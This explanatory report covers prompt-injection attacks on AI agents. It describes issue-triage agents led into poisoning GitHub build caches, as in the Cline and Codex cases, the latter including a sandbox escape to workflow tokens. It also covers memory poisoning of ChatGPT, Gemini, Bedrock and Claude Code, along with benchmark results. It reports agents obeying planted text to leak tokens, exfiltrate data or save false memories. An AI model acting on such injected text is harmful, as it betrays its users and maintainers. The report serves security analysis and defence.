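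In the TanStack attack, the upload came from code running elsewhere in the workflow, not from its publishing step. The registry's agreement covered the whole workflow, so any code running inside it could obtain a publishing token. Linsley suggested either adding a manual review or checking which step an upload came from. Checking the step would have caught this attack, but not one in which the poisoned files altered the package before the normal step published it.

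Provenance was more useful to investigators. In the Ultralytics case, PyPI could tell from it that the first bad releases had come through the project's workflow, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build. The later releases had no provenance, which indicated that they had been uploaded directly. PyPI expects such uploads to become less effective once installation tools check for the provenance a package normally has. That check would not have stopped the TanStack packages, because they had provenance.

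### How often attackers try

Attackers used this route against two widely used projects, and Khan used it twice against Angular's repositories, so it works outside the laboratory. The published cases are poor evidence of how often attackers try it or how often they fail, because almost all of them are either successful attacks or the work of researchers looking for weaknesses. Khan's list from 2024 is only a sample of the cases he was free to disclose.

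A failed attempt may leave little trace. If no privileged run restores a poisoned entry, GitHub deletes it after a week without use. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that GitHub's audit log has a documented event for deleting a cache entry but none for creating one. The list of current entries also doesn't show which run or person created each one. A maintainer who finds a suspicious entry can only check which workflows were running when it was created.

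A successful attack could be just as hard to reconstruct. Khan wrote that an investigator might find some weeks later that the source code is clean, the logs are normal, the build machine no longer exists and the cache entry has expired. Even the pull request might be gone if GitHub had banned the attacker's account.

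## Build caches reached through AI agents in public repositories

In the TanStack attack, an outsider had to open a pull request containing code, and a workflow had to build it. A maintainer can check for this danger by searching for workflows that fetch and run code from forks. That search will miss a workflow that hands bug reports to an AI agent, because the workflow's file mentions only the project's own code. But if the agent can run commands, text in a bug report may lead it to download and run an outsider's code, which is what TanStack's workflow did.

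Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a typical public repository. Whether the issue starts an AI agent depends on the workflow and on the ready-made component that runs the agent. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the components from Anthropic and OpenAI run by default only for people with write access. Others, including Google's, had no such check, so each project had to restrict access itself. A project that wants an agent to sort the public's bug reports has to turn the check off, since most people who file them lack write access. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, research by the security company Aikido, calls the setting that does this in Anthropic's component "extremely dangerous". Cline's maintainers used that setting, and OpenAI used the equivalent in its Codex repository.

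### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as a code editor extension or a command-line program. Its maker had recently celebrated five million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that had Claude, Anthropic's model, triage each new issue by sorting it and writing a first response. Any GitHub user could start this triage agent, which could run commands and edit files on its machine.

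The maintainers had limited what the run could do to the project. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the run's access token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) adds that the only secret directly exposed was the key used to pay for Claude. The run had no publishing credentials.

The triage workflow shared a cache with the nightly release, which had the secrets for publishing to three registries. Both ran on the default branch, where GitHub at the time still let every run write to the cache, whatever its declared permissions. The nightly release restored its packages from that cache.

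The credentials for Cline's nightly releases could also publish production versions. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for both kinds of release. On npm, nightly and production versions of the command-line program belonged to the same package, so one token covered both. The production workflow restored nothing from the cache and required a maintainer to approve each release, but anyone who took the nightly tokens could bypass it and upload a production version directly. In Biba's terms, the nightly job needed the highest integrity level, but it restored files that anyone with a GitHub account might have influenced.

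The rule against altering existing cache entries was still an obstacle, but Khan explains that GitHub had made it much easier to get around in November 2025 by changing how it deletes old entries.

### Ignored reports and the wrong token

Khan found the weakness in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. On 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter on the company's chat server, he wrote to a Cline developer. He wrote to the chief executive on 18 January. On 7 February he tried the security address again and received a ticket number. He published his findings two days later.

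Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began replacing credentials. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have Cline's npm and Open VSX credentials and said they still worked. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit result has stood, but Cline had not revoked every token. While replacing the npm token, someone had deleted the wrong one and left the exposed token active. Cline had checked npm's token management page for organisations, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

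At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the user had not asked for. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces a report from the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, so the unauthorised version was current for about eight hours.

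GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the incident's severity as low and gives no count of affected computers. The rating fits what the release did but is a poor measure of the access behind it, because the same token could have published a program that stole passwords. Cline had successfully replaced the tokens for its editor extension on 9 February, and in an audit it traced every version of the extension to an authorised workflow run.

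Cline has since replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones, the kind TanStack used. A short-lived token would have expired long before 17 February. But it would not have stopped an attacker who acted while the nightly job was running, as TanStack's experience in May showed, so only removing the cache from the publishing workflows closed the route.

### How the intruder got in

The evidence varies across the steps of the Cline case, though many accounts describe it as a single completed attack from a public issue to an npm release.

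| Step | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an issue could make the triage agent run a stranger's code | Khan did this in a copy of the repository, and the agent complied in every attempt | Demonstrated, but not in Cline's own repository |
| Code in the triage run could poison the nightly job's cache | Cline confirms that the two shared a cache and accepts Khan's analysis | Follows from how the system worked |
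| Someone poisoned the cache around the start of February | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in an unusual way | Probable |
| That person entered through the triage agent | It was the most obvious route | Inferred |
| The person who published on 17 February used a token exposed by this weakness | Cline identifies the token | Established by Cline's account |
| The same person poisoned the cache and published the release | Khan presumes so | Inferred |

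The failed nightly runs are the best evidence that somebody attacked the cache. Khan recognised a trace in them left by a tool he had published to demonstrate cache poisoning. One restored entry also seemed to lack the packages it should have contained. An ordinary fault might cause a similar failure, but Khan considers such faults extremely rare. Cline thanked him for identifying signs of compromise in its nightly workflows but did not say who had caused them.

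Khan did not cause the failures. He has stated that he tested only his own copy, and he had published nothing about Cline when the failures occurred. By then, Aikido had publicly described the same unsafe configuration and Khan's tool was free to download, so someone else could have found the weakness without his report.

Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder used the agent. Cline's post-mortem describes what "an attacker could" have done with the triage workflow and then the use of the token, without stating how the intruder obtained it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states outright that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Wang and colleagues also treat the case as a completed chain, but they cite Snyk for this, so their account is not independent evidence. The AI Incident Database writes that the actor "reportedly"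 exploited the agent, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

The anonymous email fits the theory that one person did everything. Its sender claimed that an npm credential still worked at a time when Cline believed it had revoked them all, and somebody used one a week later. The sender had probably tried the token or knew someone who had, but the email doesn't show where the token came from.

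### OpenAI's Codex repository

On 11 November 2026, Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, researchers at the security company Depi who use the handles Worty and Madder, published a longer chain that starts from an agent in the repository of OpenAI's Codex. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that the chain gave them control over the process that publishes Codex on npm, where developers download the package millions of times a month. Depi's scanner had flagged the repository, and some of the company's customers had assumed the alert was a mistake.

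The agent was an issue labeller that anyone could start. Wang and colleagues had used it as their worked example in May and had reported the workflow to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. The injection was therefore already known, and Depi's contribution was to ask how far an attacker could get with it.

The labelling run had no permission to publish, and a sandbox limited what the agent's commands could reach. Worty and Madder escaped the sandbox and obtained the workflow run's access tokens. They describe using these to poison a cache that a build workflow with more permissions would restore, and reaching the release process from that workflow. Codex used trusted publishing, so control of the trusted workflow would have been enough to publish, as it was at TanStack.

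Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, is more cautious about what Depi proved. The researchers ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment and did not publish a malicious version of Codex. Antipov also notes that OpenAI's public configuration used a stricter sandbox setting than the one in which Depi tested its escape. It is therefore uncertain whether the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI's repository as it stood.

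GitHub's June 2026 restriction on cache writes should have stopped the labelling run from saving a poisoned entry, unless the attacker first obtained broader permissions elsewhere. Antipov also connects the restriction to this attack and concludes that the attack depends on each workflow's exact permissions.

Depi reported the problem through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a request to a model that cannot run commands. A stranger may still be able to influence which labels the model suggests, but the model can no longer run a program that might write to a cache. OpenAI allowed Depi to publish and paid an initial reward of $1,000, but by 15 November it had not finished assessing the final amount. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the official package, and Codex users did not need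 to install a fix.

The Codex case is weaker evidence than Cline's in one way, since nobody is known to have used the route. However, it shows that restricting the agent may not be enough. Cline's agent could run commands without any serious restriction, but OpenAI's ran in a sandbox, and the researchers still found a way to the workflow's tokens under the settings they tested.

### Counting the agents that outsiders can start

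Counts of such workflows depend on where researchers look. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that used Anthropic's component, while Wang and colleagues found 5,212 by searching for references to it. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) covers a different kind, GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which a developer writes the agent's task, trigger and permitted outputs in one text file. It includes 25,014 of these workflows from 5,051 repositories and records of more than four million runs.

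*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the share of projects that use agents in their workflows, because its sample was chosen without regard to agent use. It covers 196,938 repositories, excluding forks, that had at least 300 commits (saved changes) and some activity in the preceding year. About 3% of them (6,345) had used an agent in a workflow at some time, and 4,598 still did in early October 2026. About a third of the current agent workflows appeared to do triage, the job Cline had given its agent.

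Among workflows that an issue or comment could start, 85% restricted who could start them. The other 15% let anyone start them, which is the feature that exposed Cline. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows that used `pull_request_target`, the trigger involved in the TanStack attack, and only 55% of them restricted who could start the run.

They also found that only 19% of the workflows started by issues or comments declared what their access token could do. Declaring narrow permissions is sensible, but it did not stop Cline's triage run from being able to write to the cache, so a survey of declared permissions would have counted Cline's triage agent among the more carefully configured ones.

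Ogenrwot and colleagues warn that their labels are not definitive security assessments, and the labels may overstate or understate risk. Wiz found, for example, that some restrictions were weaker than they looked. If a project let automated accounts start the agent, the checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's components could accept an outsider's automated account as a trusted one. OpenAI changed its component after Wiz's report, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

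### From exposure to exploitability

An agent workflow is exposed if an outsider's text can reach the agent. It is exploitable if that text can make the workflow do something harmful. That also depends on the model, its tools, the sandbox and how later steps use the model's output. Most published numbers are based on a test stricter than exposure but looser than exploitability.

Wang and colleagues went furthest in separating them. They used GitHub's code search, excluding forks, to find workflows that referred to the ready-made AI components they had collected. Their program traced how text from issues, pull requests and comments could move through each workflow, and two kinds of check then reduced the list.

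| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Used at least one of the AI components | 13,392 |
| Had a path from an outsider's text to an agent or a sensitive later step | 881 |
| Still open after the program accounted for access restrictions | 519 |
| Judged exploitable by the researchers on manual review | 496 |
| Of these, not previously reported | 343 |

The 496 workflows are about 3.7% of the total and belong to 440 repositories. Some weaknesses had spread by copying. Of the 519 workflows the program flagged, 93 had reused an old version of GitHub's template for summarising new issues.

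"Exploitable" here means that the researchers read the workflow and judged that an attacker with no special access could misuse it. They did not confirm this by attacking the 496 live projects. They acknowledge that some paths may fail because a secret is missing, a workflow no longer runs or a project has its own undocumented policies. Of the 343 new cases, they chose to report first the 187 whose repositories had at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, so many of them may be abandoned experiments. The program also missed some real cases. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found that 13 were genuine.

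The possible harm varied as much as the likelihood. In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from a later script that trusted the model's answer. Even a model with no tools can cause harm in such a workflow if the script uses its summary of an issue as part of a command. In 103 cases, which overlap with the 419, an outsider's text could directly influence an agent that had tools, as at Cline. Many of the effects that Wang and colleagues list are changes to labels or comments, which are a nuisance but don't threaten a release. They judged that an attacker could get commands or tools to run in 307 cases, which is usually what an attacker needs to place files in a build cache.

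Daelman's earlier research for Aikido is harder to turn into a rate because Aikido reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but not how many repositories it had examined. Daelman also writes that only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths. The article demonstrates one attack in detail, on the triage workflow for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a private copy with test credentials, text in an issue caused the agent to post its own access tokens publicly. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. That agent held valuable tokens itself, so an attacker would not have needed shared state to reach them.

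Live tests can show some things that reading workflow files cannot. *GitInject* presents a framework that tests prompt injection by running live workflows in temporary repositories instead of simulating the agent's tools. It studies configurations that let outsiders start the agent without approval, so its tests show what happens once a project is exposed but don't estimate how many projects are.

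The scans alone could not establish that anyone was trying to attack these workflows, but Microsoft (2026) reports seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. Its researchers then found that Claude Code's file-reading tool could expose credentials available to the workflow. Anthropic fixed the flaw in a later version.

No published scan counts the repositories where an attack like the one Khan described on Cline would have worked. Such an attack requires an agent that outsiders can start and lead to run code, permission for the agent's run to write to the shared cache, and a release job that restores from that cache while holding credentials worth stealing. Wang and colleagues examined the first condition in detail but did not cover ordinary cache poisoning, and Ogenrwot and colleagues recorded triggers and declared permissions. The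 496 exploitable workflows therefore include many with no release job to reach. GitHub's change in June also stopped runs started by a public issue from writing to the shared cache, but it did not make the agents harder to mislead.

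## Memory poisoning shown on deployed assistants

An attacker who poisons a build cache wants a release job's credentials. An assistant's persistent memory, by contrast, usually belongs to one person, so the later session tends to have the same permissions as the session that read the attacker's text. The attacker mainly gains time, because text that reaches the assistant only once can affect later conversations in which the user opens nothing from a stranger and has no particular reason to be careful.

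### ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes his tests with three kinds of untrusted material: a document in a connected Google Drive account, an uploaded image and a web page.

The attack worked easily through the document. ChatGPT saved each item in it as a separate memory about the user, then used those memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once, or have ChatGPT delete all the real ones. The attack also worked through the image. It failed at first through the web page, because ChatGPT read the text but would not save anything. Other wording sometimes worked, so Rehberger concluded that OpenAI had not set a firm rule outside the model to block the memory tool whenever the conversation contained untrusted text.

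ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved a memory, and the user could click it to see what had changed. Anyone who noticed it could catch a false memory and delete it.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He objected that the flaw damaged the integrity of the user's stored data and of every later conversation. The model followed the wrong text, so OpenAI's label fits the cause. But the result violated Biba's write rule, because a stranger's document changed a record that should contain only what the user wanted saved.

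Rehberger's second demonstration, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, used the same kind of memory write to do more harm. A web page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction, and in later conversations the macOS app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server Rehberger controlled. The data leaked through a weakness in how the app loaded images, which OpenAI had partly fixed in the web version in December 2023 but not in its other apps. The leak could happen without anything appearing on the screen.

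OpenAI received this demonstration in June 2024 and released a fixed app in September. The fix stopped the leak, but websites and documents could still add memories. In a statement quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*, OpenAI described prompt injection as an area of ongoing research. The company had treated the memory write as a security problem only when a later session could do something serious with it.

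A later design separated browsing from memory. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, ChatGPT used a second model to read web pages, and that model could not see the user's memories. Tenable found that a page's instructions could still reach the main model through the second model's answer. A comment on a popular website might then have altered the memories of anyone who asked for a summary. This is a good reason to hold the second model to a fixed answer format, as Costa and colleagues do. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory appeared.

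Nelson reports in *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection* that the security company Radware has since combined memory with connectors, which link ChatGPT to email and other services. Radware wanted to show that the two features together make an injection last longer and spread further.

### Gemini

Gemini, Google's assistant, generally would not use sensitive tools, including its memory, while it was processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). He uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Gemini saved the planted details only when he next gave an ordinary reply, which it treated as a request to save them. The details were a false nickname, a false age and some invented opinions, and Gemini used the saved memory when Rehberger asked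 how old he was.

The protection applied while Gemini read the document but not during the rest of the conversation, when the document's text was still present. Under Biba's low-water mark, the rest of the conversation would have stayed at the document's integrity level. Rehberger similarly recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every use of a sensitive tool once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

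Gemini showed a clear notice with a link to the saved information. Google rated the likelihood and impact of the attack as low. It told the news site Ars Technica, in an explanation reproduced by Fudzilla, that an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text. Google also said that memory had only a limited effect on a session and that the attack did not scale.

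The point about limited effect was reasonable for that version of Gemini, because the demonstration produced wrong personal details that the user could see and delete. The point about trickery is weaker, because summarising documents that other people wrote is a normal use of the product. Rehberger accepted that successful attacks might be infrequent but thought they could still affect an individual significantly.

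Google has taken some other attacks on Gemini's memory more seriously. Nassi, Cohen and Yair poisoned the same saved information through shared items such as calendar invitations. They told Google in February 2025, and according to Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, the company added several layers of protection and paid them a bounty. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, but that figure covers all their attacks on Gemini, not only the memory attacks.

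Behi's *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug* describes two further rewards from Google. One, of $1,337, was for reporting that a malicious email could alter Gemini's memory. The other, of $15,000, was for an attack on Gemini Enterprise, the business version, which can read tasks from the project-tracking service Jira. Behi created a task as one user and assigned it to another. When the second user asked for a summary of their tasks, Gemini deleted all of that user's memories. Gemini Enterprise normally asked for approval before sending an email or changing a calendar, and memory was the only data Behi found that it would change without asking.

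New rules may partly explain the difference from the earlier low rating. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's October 2025 program covers attacks that change a victim's data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, although it excludes prompt injection as such. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* include injections that change a victim's account without the victim seeing them. Under that wording, the notice in Rehberger's case would probably count against him, while a silent deletion fits well.

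### Amazon Bedrock

In the ChatGPT and Gemini cases, the assistant chose to save a memory during a conversation. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants, can create memories automatically when a session ends. A language model summarises the session, and the service adds the summary to the instructions for the same user's later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

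Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked this process in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025). The team built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, and had a user give it the address of a malicious page. The assistant's reply looked normal. Afterwards, the summarising model copied the page's hidden instructions into memory as if they were one of the session's goals. When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to an outside server.

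The user saw neither the write nor the leak. The service made the summary after the conversation had ended, when there was no natural point to show a notice. It also gave the stored text more authority than it started with. Because the summary drew on a stranger's web page, it should have had the lowest integrity level, but the service placed it alongside the developer's own instructions in the next session. In the terms of Costa and colleagues, the service endorsed the text without anyone checking it.

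Unit 42 states that this is not a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform and attributes it to the unsolved problem of prompt injection. The team used Amazon's default templates without Guardrails, an optional filter that can detect prompt attacks. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning such features on. Unit 42 agrees that these features can stop this particular attack, but reports no test with them enabled. Both companies sell filtering products. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about a lightly protected assistant that researchers built for the purpose, but provides little evidence of how a carefully configured one would have behaved.

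### Claude Code

Coding agents often keep their memories in ordinary files on the user's computer, so other software can change them. In 2026 Cisco reported MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that works this way.

The untrusted source was a software package. A user asked Claude Code to set up a repository, the agent offered to install the packages the repository needed, and the user approved. npm lets a package run its own code during installation, and this package's code rewrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed the agent's general settings so the planted text would return in each session, even after a restart.

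The stored text presented insecure practices as project requirements. When the researchers later asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the source code, where anyone who could read the repository could find it, and gave no warning. The user had seen and approved the installation but not the changes to memory, which the user could have found by opening the files.

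In Cisco's attack, the package's code already had the user's permissions and wrote the files itself, so Cisco, unlike Rehberger and Unit 42, did not need to persuade a model to save anything. Prompt injection happened only afterwards, when Claude Code read the files and followed the instructions in them.

Anthropic argued that its security model fully trusts the person using the computer, that scripts running as that person may deliberately change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. As an argument about permissions, this is hard to fault, since code with the user's full rights could steal passwords directly and would hardly need the agent's memory. But security software looks for malware that steals passwords, whereas bad advice in a text file is not obviously malicious and can remain after the user removes the package.

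Anthropic nevertheless changed the product. From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer places user memories in the system prompt, the basic instructions that the model gives most weight. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the people behind the Cisco research, calls this the right fix for the attack path they found. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority but doesn't prevent a package from writing one.

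Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) says the case shows that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). Cisco's technical account demonstrates the spread across sessions and projects on one computer, and mentions team members only as people the insecure practices could reach.

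### Same user or new privileges

In all these cases except Claude Code's, an outsider with no right to edit the user's memory got the assistant to edit it. This is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy, and it crosses the boundary between the outsider and the user's account. It is a separate question whether the memory then carried the attack across a second boundary, into a run with more permissions.

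| Case | Could the user see the write? | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Rehberger) | Yes, through a notice | The same user's later chats |
| Gemini (Rehberger) | Yes, through a notice | The same user's later questions |
| Gemini Enterprise (Behi) | Only by checking the saved memories | The same user's memory, which a colleague's task had erased |
| Bedrock Agents (Unit 42) | No | The same user's later sessions |
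| Claude Code (Cisco) | Only by checking the files | The same user's other projects |

None of these demonstrations shows a later run using permissions that the first run lacked. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so a compromise could affect only that user. Separating users' memories is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect a user whose memory the attacker has already changed.

A later session can be more valuable to an attacker even if it has the same permissions as the first. The travel assistant's first session contained little except a web page, while its later one had booking details. Claude Code most closely matches the pattern of the labelling agent and the nightly release, because a developer may install a package for a small experiment and then use the same agent on an employer's product. Cisco showed that the bad advice would persist into that later work, but not that it led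 to a harmful release.

Unit 42 found a clearer privilege problem in AgentCore, a newer Amazon service for running agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically creates an agent's permissions, which by default covered every agent in the customer's account. An attacker who controlled one minor agent could therefore read or poison the memory of a more important one. The attacker would need the identifier of the target's memory, but Unit 42 showed that the same permissions could be used to find it. Unit 42 did not show a poisoned agent misbehaving, and it assumed that the attacker had already taken over the first agent.

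Unit 42 reported the problem to Amazon in November 2025. Amazon responded that nobody should use the toolkit's automatic permissions in production, and added a warning to its documentation. That advice is sound, but defaults meant for testing tend to end up in production, and the warning only helps developers who go back and read it.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Researchers carried out the attacks described above. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) reports attempts by companies. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security team examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law.

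Most of the attempts used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, not a criminal group. The team traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to become more visible in AI answers. The maker of CiteMET, one of these tools, told de Wet that the word "remember" was never intended to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

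Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, but it does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned recommendation is invented. Microsoft also does not give the total number of links examined, so the share that tried to plant a memory is unknown. The 50 prompts from 31 companies show that businesses have taken up the technique, but they do not establish that it is "already widespread", as Microsoft claims.

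One of these links changes a person's decision only if the person clicks it, the assistant saves the request, a later session recalls the memory, and the memory alters the answer. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. In one laboratory test in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a memory system stored the planted text in every run, but the agent acted on it in fewer than 2% of later tasks.

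Products also change between tests. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The text behind Rehberger's second ChatGPT demonstration stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find a replacement. Each demonstration shows that an attack was possible on the version tested, but not whether today's version is vulnerable or how often the attack would have succeeded on other people's accounts.

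Later papers sometimes omit these distinctions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gemini demonstration, the Bedrock demonstration and Microsoft's study together as "real-world incidents". Rehberger and Unit 42 attacked only their own test set-ups, and Microsoft identified no victim.

The buttons expose a weakness that the demonstrations with documents and web pages did not. Many defences against prompt injection, including one that Microsoft lists for Copilot, try to separate the user's instructions from outside content. But the button's link fills the chat box with the company's text, so the assistant receives it as the user's own message. A careful user can see the full request by hovering over the button or reading the filled-in text. Copilot also lets users view and delete saved memories, but someone who finds a company described there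 as a trusted source may not remember clicking the button that added it.

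## Controlled experiments on writing and recalling poisoned memories

Controlled experiments on memory poisoning run hundreds or thousands of cases and count how many get through each of four stages: the agent reads the attacker's text, the memory stores it, a later session recalls it, and the agent acts on it. The counts differ widely between agents, and much of the difference comes from how freely the memory software stores and recalls text.

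### Notation for updating and recalling memory

Yang and colleagues describe the cycle in a compact notation. They number an agent's sessions from 1 to T and give each session one task. In session t, the user makes a request xₜ, the agent takes actions and receives results from its tools, and the session ends with a response. The full record of the session is τₜ. Two equations describe what happens to the memory:

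cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Mₜ is the content of the memory after session t, and M₀ is an empty memory. The retrieval function ρ (rho) takes the new request and the memory left by the previous session, and returns cₜ, the text the agent receives along with the request. The update function U combines the old memory with the record of the session that just ended. U can copy the record, extract facts from it or rewrite older entries, and ρ can be a simple search or something more elaborate. Neither equation carries an integrity label from one session to the next.

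The attacker controls one tool result in one session, t₀. If the tool would have returned o, the agent instead receives o ∥ p, which is o followed by the attacker's text, p. The user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results are unchanged. A last function, ψ (psi), equals 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted in a session and 0 otherwise. The attacker inserts p only in session t₀, so in this design p must pass through U and then ρ to affect a later session.

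### Early attacks and the access they assumed

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. They assumed that the attacker could add a few records directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base and knew which model the agent used to search it. The attack also required a later request to contain a particular phrase. Under these conditions, the agent retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, although fewer than one record in a thousand was malicious.

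The researchers changed M by hand and then tested ρ and the agent's behaviour, so their result is not evidence that an outsider could get text through U. They point out that some agents search sources that strangers can edit, such as Wikipedia. This makes the assumption that an attacker can change M realistic for a knowledge base, but less so for a private memory.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attack that poisons an agent's memory without direct access to it. The attack, MINJA, requires only sending the agent requests and reading its answers, as an ordinary user can. The agents they tested stored past requests with the reasoning that followed, and reused those most similar to a new request as worked examples. All users shared one memory bank, so an attacker's exchanges could become the examples that misled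 the agent when someone else asked a similar question. In the medical case, a request about one patient could make the agent fetch another patient's prescriptions.

On average, Dong and colleagues got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and misled the agent in 76.8%. One user could attack another because the agent treated one user's exchange as guidance for everyone. They argue that shared memory banks are common because agents benefit from many varied examples. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to do something like take over the victim's account.

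Someone who can only publish a web page or send an email has neither kind of access. Most of the 2026 experiments assume this weaker attacker, who controls something the agent will read.

### Two agents running the same model

Dash and colleagues published MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, in June 2026. They ran the cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, each with its default instructions and memory settings. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between them should come mainly from the software around the model.

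The researchers identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The agent has standing orders to save whatever seems useful, and judges that a piece of text qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long session into a summary, for example when its context window fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. OpenClaw doesn't do this, so 240 of the cases apply only to HERMES.

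After the first session, a separate language model (the judge) checks the memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If either is there, a new session begins with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's behaviour reflects the instruction. In the table, "used" is the percentage of stored cases in which the instruction influenced the later session.

| What the attacker relied on | OpenClaw stored | OpenClaw used | HERMES stored | HERMES used |
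|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An instruction that took effect after the user's next reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| The summary of a long session | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact that seemed worth saving | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A false record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A reusable procedure | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |
| Mean of the rows | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

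HERMES stored harmful content about twice as often as OpenClaw, and the content it stored was almost four times as likely to influence later sessions. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and recalls. HERMES has looser instructions about what to save, and it condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, which an attacker's document can easily trigger. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw retrieves a stored memory only if it decides to search for one. The results for false facts fit this explanation well. False facts contain no command, so whether they are saved depends on the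 agent's judgement, and HERMES accepted them almost eight times as often as OpenClaw did.

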